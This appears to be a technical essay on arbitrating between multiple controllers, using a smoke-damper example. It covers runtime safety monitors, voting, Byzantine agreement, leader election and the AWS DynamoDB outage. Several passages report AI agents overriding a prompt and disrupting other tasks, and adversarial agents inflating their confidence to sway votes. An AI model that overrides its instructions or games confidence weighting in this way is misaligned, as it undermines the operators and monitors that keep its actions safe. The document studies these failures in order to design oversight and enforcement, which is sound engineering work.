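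Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described an early version called Simplex. They wanted to let factories install new control software without stopping production or risking an accident. In a demonstration, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving, and invited the audience to put bugs in the control program. They report that the audience's changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

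The capable controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

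The monitor must act before something unsafe happens. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor must therefore be able to identify the recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at speed *v* towards a wall at distance *d*, with maximum braking *a*, is in a recoverable state if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. At 20 metres a second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs at least 25 metres to stop.

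In every cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the capable controller's command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the monitor passes the command. Otherwise, the simple controller acts. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, because the monitor has checked every command it passes and the simple controller keeps the system recoverable. This argument assumes that the monitor's measurements and predictions are accurate, but it assumes nothing about the capable controller, which may send wrong commands or none at all.

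For the damper, the monitor could be a small circuit that reads the smoke detector directly and checks once a second. This makes even the slow motor usable, because the circuit doesn't have to wait for the smoke agent's next message. The slow motor moves eight percentage points a second, so if the damper is *p*% open *t* seconds after smoke arrives, the state is recoverable when *t* + *p*/8 ≤ 30. If the damper is 80% open, the monitor can let the air-quality agent's command stand at second 19, but it has to start closing the damper at second 20, the last recoverable moment.

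### Switching too early or too late

The monitor waits because the alarm may be false. In an invented example, steam sets off the detector 50 times a year and clears within 15 seconds 40 of those times. A monitor that acts immediately closes the damper needlessly 50 times a year, while one that waits 15 seconds does so 10 times. Waiting 20 seconds might avoid a few more closures, but the damper would then miss the deadline if its motor took 11 seconds instead of 10.

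The designers of Auto GCAS faced a similar choice. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that a takeover would not count as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, so switching too early can reduce safety as well as convenience.

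Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that overestimating the set of recoverable states is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the simple backup controller take over sooner than necessary. Their method calculates recoverable states in advance for different conditions and several backup controllers, then combines the relevant results while the robot runs. They tested it on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

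The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the state is recoverable, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, so many designs latch the override until a separate release condition is met.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run correctly in every cycle. An operating-system crash that stops either of them removes the protection, so the damper's monitor, like its arbiter, should not run on the home hub. Several monitors can also disagree. For example, an aircraft might be able to avoid the ground only by entering forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, but the designer still has to rank the dangers.

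It is less clear how to apply Simplex to AI agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls this an open question because the failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols instead of hardware faults or explicit logic errors. The cause should matter little to a monitor that judges only the resulting state. Defining the recoverable states is harder. Two numbers are enough to define them for the damper, but there is no such short description for an agent that edits files and sends email. A deleted file is recoverable while a backup exists, but a sent email usually isn't, and nobody can list every harmful email in advance. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that this kind of open-endedness makes any single layer of enforcement insufficient for such agents. The prospects are better for physical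 equipment, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the safeguard during operation.

### Adding more layers

Brooks hoped that designers could keep adding layers without changing the old ones. Gat argues in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the approach reached its limit with Herbert, a robot that fetched soda cans in an office. Gat found no record of Herbert ever completing the task flawlessly.

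Gat quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried subsumption and found that it was not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low layer can force engineers to redesign the whole controller. Hartley and Pipitone also found that a low layer should sometimes override a higher one, which the basic scheme does not provide for.

Brooks's trials include a mild case of hidden interaction. When a sonar error placed the robot's goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. Avoid followed its rules and sent no command, so the robot stood still. The robot recovered when a level 2 module detected that it was idle and started a new search, but each added layer brings more such combinations to check.

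Gat prefers higher layers to give lower ones input or advice instead of overriding them. Two small robots built this way, Tooth and Rocky III, completed dozens of trials without failing, although Gat concedes that Herbert's task was much more ambitious. Later designs settled on three layers. A fast controller connects sensors to motors, a sequencer chooses which behaviour the controller runs, and a planner does the slow reasoning. A language model would fit best as the planner, since the lower layers keep working while it computes.

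In a layered design for a ventilation damper, the air-quality agent would send a carbon dioxide target instead of a damper position. A small program would move the damper to meet the target and close it whenever there was smoke. A bad target could waste heat or leave the air stale, but it couldn't hold the damper open in a fire. But the agent could request only what the program's author had anticipated.

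Prescott and colleagues suggest adding an arbiter, a central mechanism that selects among the layers. They argue that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do this in vertebrates.

### A tutoring system with safety on top

*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) applies subsumption to a mathematics tutor. Six specialised agents handle ethics, assessment, feedback, hints, motivation and progress to the next problem. Despite the system's name, Ensemble of Specialized LLMs, fixed rules make the agents' decisions and a language model only puts the result into words. A central program, the orchestrator, ranks safety first, followed by assessment, feedback, hints and motivation. If the hint agent proposes a full hint before the student has tried the problem, the ethics agent's denial suppresses it.

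In 2,400 simulations with artificial students, the system always required an attempt before a hint. A single language model working alone followed the tutoring rules 62.4% of the time. It produced larger gains in estimated mastery (0.70 versus 0.40), but it also gave more hints per dialogue (6.8 versus 0.44), and Kadir argues that the extra help inflated its result. A program that enforces a rule directly should comply perfectly, but compliance doesn't show that real students learn more, which Kadir has yet to test. Both systems used a small language model, and a stronger one might have followed the rules better by itself.

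This design keeps little of Brooks's mechanism. The overrides have no timers, a central program makes the choice, and "higher" now means more important. The result is mostly a ranked list, whose main advantage is that a faulty hint agent can't silence the ethics agent. The denial does resemble inhibition if it blocks only the hint and lets encouragement through, but Kadir's account is inconsistent on whether it does. In one passage the orchestrator chooses a single agent and mutes the others, and in another it passes on an ordered list of decisions.

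If the language model is unavailable, the tutor falls back on prewritten sentences, much as Brooks intended for silent failures. A wrong output is harder to contain because the model writes its reply after the ranking, and it could reveal the answer in a sentence meant only to encourage. The design relies on instructing the model in its prompt not to change the decisions. A separate program that checked each finished reply for the answer and blocked it if necessary would be closer to the robot's halt wire.

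## Letting the controllers vote

Ranking and layering require a designer to decide in advance which controller matters more. The designer has no basis for choosing among three smoke agents with the same job, because nobody knows beforehand which one will go wrong. With voting, the arbiter compares their commands and follows the agents that agree.

### Counting the commands

Under exact majority voting, the arbiter forwards a command if more than half of the controllers send exactly that command. A *k*-of-*n* rule sets how many votes a particular command needs. For example, a 2-of-3 rule for closing shuts the damper whenever at least two of the three controllers send the close command. Middle-value selection takes the median of the commands, and averaging takes the mean.

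| Commands | Exact majority | Middle value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smoke agents, one of them faulty: 0%, 0%, 80% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Smoke, energy and air-quality agents: 0%, 10%, 80% | None | 10% | 30% |

As described earlier, the middle value masks the faulty smoke agent but overrules the only specialised agent that has detected smoke. The average leaves the damper more than a quarter open in both cases. Among the specialised agents, no command wins an exact majority. The damper still closes, which is right in a fire, but only because closing is its default action.

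Adding voters would not help. If the building gained a second energy agent and a second air-quality agent, the five commands would have a median of 10% and an average of 36%. The result depends on how many agents the developers installed for each job, which has nothing to do with whether there is a fire. Voting is therefore misleading among specialised controllers, though it suits redundant ones. A building can still use voting for part of the problem by letting three smoke agents vote and giving their joint command the top rank.

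Averaging is risky even among redundant controllers. Rushby (1991), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model*, describes the AFTI-F16, an experimental fighter whose three flight computers read their sensors at slightly different moments. Their results could differ without any fault, so the engineers accepted differences of 15% plus an allowance for how fast the value was changing. With limits that wide, a failing sensor can pull an average far off before the system excludes it, and the average jumps when the sensor is excluded.

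Middle-value selection limits the damage from a bad value without identifying its source. In 2005, a Boeing 777 on autopilot suffered an upset between Australia and Malaysia. According to Johnson and Holloway, investigators found that a software flaw had let the aircraft's systems use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment* credits a middle-value selector in the flight computer with moderating the effect. Engineers had included the selector early in the design, then judged it unnecessary because their tests indicated such bad data could not occur.

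Exact majority voting requires working controllers to send identical commands. The Space Shuttle's main flight computers could do this because identical computers running the same instructions on the same inputs produce the same outputs (Cox, *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*, 2007). But two copies of a language model may word the same decision differently. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) draws on research into approximate agreement, which does not require identical values, though for the damper a fixed list of commands is simpler.

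### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each of three smoke agents misses 5% of fires and raises a false alarm 2% of the times steam reaches the detectors, and that their errors are independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption for agents that share a language model or a detector.

Under a 1-of-3 rule, the damper stays open in a fire only if all three agents miss the fire, which has a probability of 0.05³. Under 2-of-3, it stays open if at least two miss the fire, a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³. Under 3-of-3, it stays open if any agent misses the fire, a probability of 1 − 0.95³. The false-closure figures use the same formulas, but with those for 1-of-3 and 3-of-3 swapped, 0.02 in place of 0.05, and 0.98 in place of 0.95.

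| Rule for closing | Missed fires | False closures when there is steam |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 5% | 2% |
| 1-of-3 | 0.0125% | 5.88% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.118% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |

Only the 2-of-3 rule does better than a single agent on both counts, but whether it is the best choice depends on how much harm each error does and how often it can occur. Suppose steam reaches the detectors 1,000 times for every real fire. Changing from 2-of-3 to 1-of-3 would then prevent an average of 0.007 missed fires and add about 58 false closures per real fire, so it would be worthwhile only if one missed fire did more harm than about 8,100 false closures. Changing from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 would be worthwhile if one missed fire did more harm than about nine false closures, so the 2-of-3 rule is best between those two values.

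The designer must also decide how to count an agent that has crashed. If the arbiter treats its silence as a vote against closing, the two remaining agents must both detect the fire, and they miss 9.75% of fires, almost twice as many as one agent alone. If the arbiter treats silence as a vote to close, the miss rate is 0.25%, but false closures rise to 3.96%. When closing the damper is safe, it is better to count silence as a vote to close and raise an alarm, as under fixed priority.

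The arbiter also needs a rule for abstentions. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) models agents that vote only when they are confident enough, and derives limits on the chance that the group is wrong. If the arbiter requires a majority of the votes cast, one agent can decide alone when the other two abstain. Always requiring two votes prevents this.

Voting also changes how long the damper takes to respond. Suppose the three smoke agents send at seconds 0, 7 and 13 of each 20-second cycle, and each vote remains valid for 24 seconds. Under 2-of-3 voting, the second vote arrives at most 14 seconds after the smoke. The arbiter then takes one second and the slow motor takes ten to close the damper from 80%, so the damper closes within 25 seconds and meets the deadline. But if one agent misses the fire, the other two votes can take 20 seconds to arrive. The damper then closes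 31 seconds after the smoke, just past the deadline.

### A result nobody proposed

Voting can go wrong even among redundant controllers if they vote separately on decisions that affect each other. Suppose an exhaust fan draws air through three dampers, and at least one must stay open while it runs. Three controllers each propose a safe plan that leaves only one damper open, but each chooses a different damper. If they vote on each damper separately, the majority will close all three.

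| | Damper A | Damper B | Damper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Agent 2 | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Agent 3 | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Vote on each damper | Closed, 2 to 1 | Closed, 2 to 1 | Closed, 2 to 1 |

The arbiter closes all three dampers, a combination that no agent proposed and every agent classed as unsafe. The same thing could happen when AI agents vote on a configuration file one setting at a time.

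This is a form of the discursive dilemma, a result from judgment aggregation, the theory of how groups can combine logically connected judgments. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives a version with three judges, who hold a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant broke it. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three judges find the defendant not liable. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved that no systematic procedure solves the problem in general.

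*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that in elections, too, voting separately on three proposals can produce the combination that the fewest voters chose. In one California referendum, no voter was on the winning side of every proposal.

The problem can't arise with only two dampers. If two of three agents vote to close damper A and two vote to close damper B, at least one agent must have voted to close both, and no agent proposes that. With three dampers, no single agent has to belong to all three majorities. Requiring all three agents to agree before any damper closes would remove the danger, because the arbiter would then close every damper only if every agent had proposed closing them all. In the example, all three dampers would stay open, which no agent proposed either but which is safe for the fan.

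Another remedy is to vote on whole plans. Each agent submits settings for all three dampers, the arbiter rejects any plan that closes them all, and the plan with the most votes wins. The winner is always a safe plan that some agent proposed. In the example, each plan gets one vote, so the arbiter also needs a rule for ties, such as a fixed order of preference.

Whole-plan voting becomes harder as the number of settings grows. Ten dampers have 1,023 permitted plans, so agents that agree on almost everything may still submit different ones. Suppose seven of nine agents each submit a different plan, but no two of these plans differ on more than two dampers. If the other two agents submit the same faulty plan, it wins with two votes, because every other plan has only one. A short list of approved plans makes this less likely, but it rules out plans that nobody thought of in advance.

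A designer can instead let the agents vote on some settings and have the arbiter work out the rest from the results. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes a premise-based procedure, in which the group votes on the premises and infers the conclusions, and notes that a designer can set it up to guarantee a consistent result. Here the agents could vote on dampers A and B, and the arbiter would open C whenever both of the others closed. C would open only because it was decided last, so the order matters. If the agents vote strategically, voting in sequence can also produce a result that all of them rank near the bottom. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* shows that changing the order cannot fully prevent this.

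### Byzantine faults

All of these rules assume that each agent sends its vote to one working arbiter. In that case, a group of 2*m* + 1 redundant agents can outvote *m* faulty members, so three agents are enough to mask one fault. Agents that must reach the same decision by exchanging messages, without a central arbiter, need more participants because a faulty agent can send conflicting messages to different peers. This is a Byzantine fault, which the Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll defines in *Murphy Was an Optimist* as any fault that "presents different symptoms to different observers".

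In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, showed that three participants can't mask even one such fault with ordinary messages. Suppose a detector computer sends orders to two damper computers, X and Y, which must always act alike. They may tell each other what they heard. Consider two situations:

1. The detector computer is working and orders both dampers to close. Y is faulty and tells X that the order was to open. X must still close its damper, because it has to obey a working detector computer.
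2. The detector computer is faulty. It orders X to close and Y to open, and Y correctly tells X that it heard "open".

X receives the same messages in both situations, so it must close its damper in both. By the same reasoning, Y must obey the order it received directly and open its damper. In the second situation, X and Y therefore do opposite things, even though both are working correctly.

A fourth participant solves the problem. The detector computer sends its order to X, Y and Z, and each relays what it received to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three values it holds. If Z is faulty, X and Y each hold two correct copies of the order, which outvote Z's false one. If the detector computer is faulty and sends "close", "open" and "close", all three damper computers end up with the same three values and follow the majority, "close". If a message is missing or there is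 no majority, they use a default agreed in advance.

The minimum number of participants needed to mask *m* faults is 3*m* + 1, so two faults require seven participants and three require ten. Suppose a procedure let six participants mask two faults. Three computers could then run it by imitating two participants each. A fault in one computer would corrupt at most two of the six participants, so the procedure would mask it. But three computers can't mask a fault, so no such procedure exists. The same argument works for any *m*.

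The number of messages grows much faster. One order takes 9 messages among four participants. With seven, the procedure needs an extra round of relaying and takes 156. If every participant has a reading to share, the totals are 36 and 1,092. Lamport and colleagues also show that approximate agreement needs just as many participants as exact agreement, so letting the dampers settle within a few percentage points of each other wouldn't reduce the number required.

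Signatures that nobody can forge reduce the number of participants needed. If the detector computer signs its orders, X and Y can show each other what they received. If the orders differ, both know that the detector computer is faulty and apply the same default. Three participants are then enough to agree despite one fault. This assumes that messages arrive correctly and that a participant can tell when one is missing.

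The damper computers can agree on a wrong command. If the detector computer sends them all the same wrong reading, they will agree on it. The system therefore still needs several detectors, and the computers must agree on each detector's reading before they vote.

Some systems for language-model agents reduce this message traffic by having a leader propose an answer for the others to accept or reject. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that each faulty leader wastes a round. If a round took 12 seconds, two faulty leaders in a row would use 24 of the 30 seconds the damper has in a fire. The paper proposes a method without leaders.

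### When the vote removes working computers

During launch and re-entry, four Space Shuttle computers ran the same program. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* explains how they checked one another. Each computer added its critical outputs into a single check value, sent it to the others and compared theirs with its own. After two mismatches in a row, it voted that the other computer had failed. Two such votes triggered a warning to the crew. The actuators also voted, combining the forces from four separate channels, so one wrong command could do little harm in the meantime.

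The computers had a similar rule for errors in the data they received. According to Cox, if several computers reported the same error, the system attributed it to the equipment that had sent the data. If only one reported it, the system attributed it to that computer and dropped the computer from the group after two errors in a row.

This rule failed in May 2008, while technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124. NASA's case collection *System Agreement Failures* reports that computer 4 disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 also disagreed with all the others, forcing a halt to the countdown. During troubleshooting, the remaining two computers also disagreed with each other, so no two of the four agreed.

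A diode had cracked in a unit that sent data to the computers, and the crack weakened some of the bits in its messages. Computer 4 probably had the least sensitive receiver and lost those bits first. As the crack widened, the other computers lost them too. The system treated each computer that missed the data as the source of the error, although none of the computers was faulty.

NASA concludes that four computers would have been enough to tolerate this fault if the designers had written the logic correctly. Under the relay procedure, the computers would have exchanged what they received from the unit and then voted on it, so computer 4 could have used the value the other three had read. Even if two computers had read the data and two had missed it, all four would have applied the same tie rule to the same reports and stayed in agreement. The weakness had already appeared in a laboratory,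 when a technician fitted the wrong resistors to a data cable and split the four computers two against two.

Driscoll calls rules that let a group expel its members inherently dangerous, because one Byzantine fault can cause the group to expel working computers. He considers it safer to build each unit from two halves that check each other, and to have the unit shut itself down when they differ. But if a group of four keeps a failed voter, a second failure can produce a two-against-two tie. Removing the first failed voter avoids this, because the two working voters can then outvote the second. For the smoke agents, a reasonable compromise is for the arbiter to raise an alarm when an agent is repeatedly outvoted and let a person decide whether to remove it.

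When only two voters remain, the system can detect a disagreement but can't identify which voter is wrong. The Shuttle's computers then relied on self-tests. Sklaroff calculates that two computers are less likely to fail than one only if the tests catch more than half of the failures. Someone who runs two AI agents as a check on each other faces the same problem, and a language model has no comparably reliable way to test its judgement.

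Controllers can disagree even when no part is broken. On the AFTI-F16's 44th test flight, small differences in sensor noise and timing caused the three computers to take different branches of their program. Rushby reports that each computer declared that the others had failed. The backup did not take over, because its designers had not expected two computers to fail at once, and the pilot flew home on a single computer. The engineers repaired several similar problems by making the computers vote on which branch to take, so that they all acted on the same decision.

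Copies of a middle-value selector can split in the same way if they also exclude suspicious inputs. Suppose three sensors read 41, about 50 and 59, and each selector blocks any input more than 10 away from the middle value. A selector that samples the middle sensor at 52 blocks the 41, while another that samples it at 48 blocks the 59. From then on, the two selectors use different sets of sensors. The three smoke agents send at different seconds, so their arbiter should wait at least a full cycle before treating a disagreement as a fault.

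### Weighting votes by confidence

When the controllers are AI agents, their votes can be weighted by confidence. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes CP-WBFT, a method that probes each agent for its confidence and weights its answer accordingly. The weights help if they reflect how likely each agent is to be right. But if agents report their own confidence, a faulty agent can set the weight of its own vote.

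Suppose two smoke agents detect thin smoke and vote to close the damper, each with a confidence of 0.45, while a faulty third agent votes to keep it open with a confidence of 1.0. If votes are weighted by confidence, the damper stays open by 1.0 to 0.9, whereas with equal votes it would close by two to one. The third agent need not be malicious, since a model that misreads its sensor may report the same confidence.

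*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT with seven agents, one of which gave poor answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. When every agent could message every other, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% before the agents communicated to 14.3% afterwards.

In their alternative, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' own ratings. It discards up to a set number of the answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. On the same questions, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. However, an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong. The tests also covered only one kind of attack and only questions with known answers.

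A further test shows that elaborate schemes can do worse than a simple majority vote. Four agents using GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversarial agents on problems from a mathematics competition. The four began with the right answer every time. After six rounds of communication, their accuracy was 10% under CP-WBFT and 93% under the new method. A majority vote on the seven original answers would have been right on every problem and needed only seven model calls per problem, compared with 91 for the new method.

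*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) notes that majority voting, which gives every agent an equal vote, becomes much less effective once at least half of the agents are adversarial. It also describes schemes that weight agents by their past accuracy, which gives some protection. A track record is harder to fake than a confidence rating, but an agent that has been reliable for months can still go wrong, and its errors then carry extra weight.

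*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes an arbiter that settles conflicts between two entries in a shared memory by scoring each one. The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1, for how recent the entry is, how good its verified evidence is and how often the agent has been right on that subject. The arbiter also records each agent's stated confidence but never uses it. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, the arbiter abstains, leaving the old entry in force and storing the new one beside it.

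Suppose the existing entry is a day old, comes from a database and was written by an agent with no track record. With the default settings, it scores 0.5 for recency, 0.9 for evidence and 0.5 for trust, an average of 0.63. A new, unsupported claim from another agent with no track record scores 1.0 for recency, 0.3 for evidence and 0.5 for trust, an average of 0.60, and the arbiter abstains. If the second agent had a trust score of 0.9, its claim would average 0.73 and replace the database entry with no more evidence than before. A designer who wants evidence to prevail would have to give it more than a third of the weight.

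In a synthetic test of 3,456 cases, this arbiter wrongly replaced a correct value in 12.7% of the cases it decided, compared with 23.3% for a last-write-wins rule. But it decided only 58% of the cases, compared with 97% for the rule, and gave the right answer in fewer cases overall (40% versus 57%). A disputed database entry can be left unresolved for a while, but a damper always has to be in some position. If its arbiter abstained this often, the default action would settle about four in ten disputes.

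## Giving one controller the authority, and passing it on

Under designated authority, only one controller at a time may command the actuator. Other controllers can send requests to that controller, but the actuator ignores any commands they send it directly. This avoids tied votes and the case where an arbiter scores competing claims but selects none of them. Difficulty arises when the controller with the authority crashes, or loses the authority without detecting the loss.

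### Owners, leaders and coordinators

One controller can own an actuator permanently. If the air-quality agent owned the damper, the energy agent would have to request a smaller opening from it. This arrangement is easy to build and suits an actuator that mainly serves one purpose, but if the owner crashes, no other agent can move the actuator.

A leader is one of several redundant controllers and holds the authority for a limited time. For example, three copies of an agent could run on separate computers, with one commanding the damper and the other two ready to take over.

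A coordinating agent receives requests from specialised controllers, such as the smoke, air-quality and energy agents, and chooses one position. It is an arbiter that uses judgement instead of a fixed rule. If it has standby copies, the copy in charge is also a leader.

All three forms need something outside the agents to enforce the authority, as Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LeaseGuard* with two small language models. They wrote 60 tasks that each conflicted with a healthy task already using the same file, network port or computing capacity. The models disrupted the existing task in 73.3% of trials when a prompt told them to preserve it, but never when a program checked who owned the resource before each action. They completed 95.0% of their own tasks with the prompt and 91.7% with the program, often by accepting an alternative that the program offered, such as a different file.

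The models disrupted the existing task in 87.5% of trials, both with no protection and with a lock that made the agents take turns but didn't record who owned what. Larger models would probably follow the prompt more often, but a model that follows it can still miss that something else depends on a file.

The ownership records in this experiment expired unless the owner renewed them, so another agent could displace an owner that was working properly but had missed a renewal. Any scheme that lets authority pass from one controller to another carries this risk.

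### Handing over to a new leader

Suppose A, B and C are copies of a coordinating agent for the damper, and A is the leader. A handover has five parts.

1. **Heartbeat.** A sends a short message every five seconds to show that it is running.
2. **Timeout.** If three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, B and C assume that A has failed.
3. **Lease.** A's authority lasts 15 seconds, and each heartbeat renews it. If A crashes, its authority runs out even though nobody can reach A to withdraw it.
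4. **Election.** B and C compete for the next lease, and only one can win.
5. **Command number.** Each lease has a higher number than the one before, and the leader attaches that number to every command. The damper remembers the highest number it has received and refuses any command with a lower one.

An election can be simple if the candidates share a reliable storage service. Willison, in *Leader Election With S3 Conditional Writes*, summarises a method by the software engineer Gunnar Morling. Each candidate looks for the lock file with the highest number. If that file, say number 7, has expired, the candidate tries to create number 8. The storage service lets only one candidate create a file with that name, so only one can win. The file's number can also serve as the command number. Without such a service, the candidates have to reach agreement among themselves, which is easy to get wrong.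 Google's *Managing Critical State*, a chapter on running reliable services, recommends using an agreement system that has been formally proven and thoroughly tested.

The winner also needs the information the old leader held. In Khan's system for sharing data among agents, the leader kept a record of what each agent had read, but only on its own machine, so a new leader couldn't detect when an agent was writing based on old data. Khan's fix is to copy each record to the other machines in the background. For the damper, B and C should receive every request that A receives. Otherwise the new leader might wait up to 20 seconds for the smoke agent's next message.

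### How long a handover takes

In this example, an election takes 10 seconds, and the new leader needs another 10 to make its first decision because a language model takes time to respond. Suppose A crashes just after a heartbeat, at the moment smoke reaches the detectors.

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A sends a heartbeat and crashes; smoke arrives |
| 15 | The third heartbeat fails to arrive, and A's lease expires |
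| 25 | B wins the election |
| 35 | B sends its first command, 0% |
| 38 | The fast motor finishes closing the damper from 80% |

The command comes five seconds after the 30-second deadline, before the motor has started. With the slow motor, the damper would close at second 45.

Heartbeats every two seconds would cut the timeout from 15 seconds to 6. B's command would then arrive at second 26, and the fast motor would close the damper just after second 29. The slow motor would still be too late, because the election, the decision and the closing together take 30 seconds, which leaves no time to detect the crash.

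However, a shorter timeout makes it more likely that B will replace a leader that is still running. Kleppmann (2016), a distributed systems researcher, points out that a timeout is only a guess that something is wrong, since the network may just be slow. In an invented example, A's heartbeats stop for more than 6 seconds 20 times a month and for more than 15 seconds once a month. Cutting the timeout from 15 seconds to 6 raises needless takeovers from 1 to 20 a month, and after each one A may resume and act as if it were still the leader.

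Language models make such pauses more common. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent a 30-second lease to edit a shared document. When leases were too short, they expired while the model was still writing, and the system threw away valid work. A separate program could keep renewing the lease while the model runs, but it might continue after the model has stopped working.

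It is better if fire protection does not depend on a handover. The damper described earlier starts to close after 25 seconds without a command and takes four seconds to shut, so it would be closed by second 29 even with no leader. The handover then only has to restore normal ventilation. Stale air takes ten minutes to become a problem, so the timeout can be much longer than 15 seconds.

### Two leaders at once

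Suppose A holds lease number 7 and decides to open the damper to 80%, but its computer freezes just before sending the command. B then gets lease number 8, receives a report of the smoke and sends 0%. When A's computer recovers, it sends the 80% command without detecting that B has taken over. The damper rejects this command because its number, 7, is lower than the 8 on B's command. Without these numbers, the damper would reopen during the fire.

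Kleppmann explains that A can freeze after checking its lease but before sending a command, so the check is not enough. The network can also delay a command after A has sent it, and in one incident at GitHub, messages arrived about 90 seconds late. The database HBase once had this fault, and etcd, a system for storing shared settings, comes with two small programs that reproduce it. *Leader Election* (Medworth, 2025) explains the need for command numbers using a serious outage at Google, which had thought the service involved was doing everything right.

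The numbers have to rise with each new leader. Kleppmann criticises Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, because it gives each lock holder a random value. The damper could use such values to detect that two commands came from different leaders, but not to identify the current leader.

The procedure described so far also has a gap, because the damper starts refusing number 7 only after it has received number 8. B wins the election at second 25 but sends its first command at second 35, so if A recovers at second 30, the damper will still obey A. B should send its number to the damper as soon as it wins, before it decides on a position. The damper must also keep the number through a power cut.

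A current number shows only that the command comes from the current leader. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the number entitles a command to be evaluated but creates no presumption that it is correct. The damper should still check the command against the list of permitted commands.

Command numbers can't undo an action that has already happened. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of a coordinator that may authorise two payments and assigns one to each of two agents. The first agent makes its payment. The second sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes it failed and gives that allowance to the first agent, which pays again. Then the delayed payment goes through, making three in all. The solution is to keep the allowance reserved until the payment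 service confirms what happened, however long that takes. Some of the allowance may therefore stay reserved permanently.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a long outage in its northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to redundant programs that updated the same internet addresses.

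Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in DNS, the internet's address directory, and receives the address of a load balancer, which spreads requests across many servers. These addresses change often, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner writes plans that list the load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently in separate locations, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

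Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through a list of DynamoDB's names, and if another Enactor was updating a name, it waited and tried again. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the details in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. To take turns, the Enactors used a lock, a record of who held it and when it would expire. On the night of the outage, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind while the Planner kept producing new plans.

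The plan numbers below are illustrative.

| Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Live plan |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 110 is newer than the live plan | | 109 |
| Waits for the lock | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Starts deleting very old plans | 110 |
| | Deletes plan 110 | None |

Deleting the live plan removed every address for DynamoDB's main name in the region, so programs could no longer connect to it. The Enactors couldn't repair the damage. According to Kazuya's transcript, each update had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing so that engineers could return to it. The code couldn't handle a missing plan, so every Enactor's updates failed. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the source 50 minutes later and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

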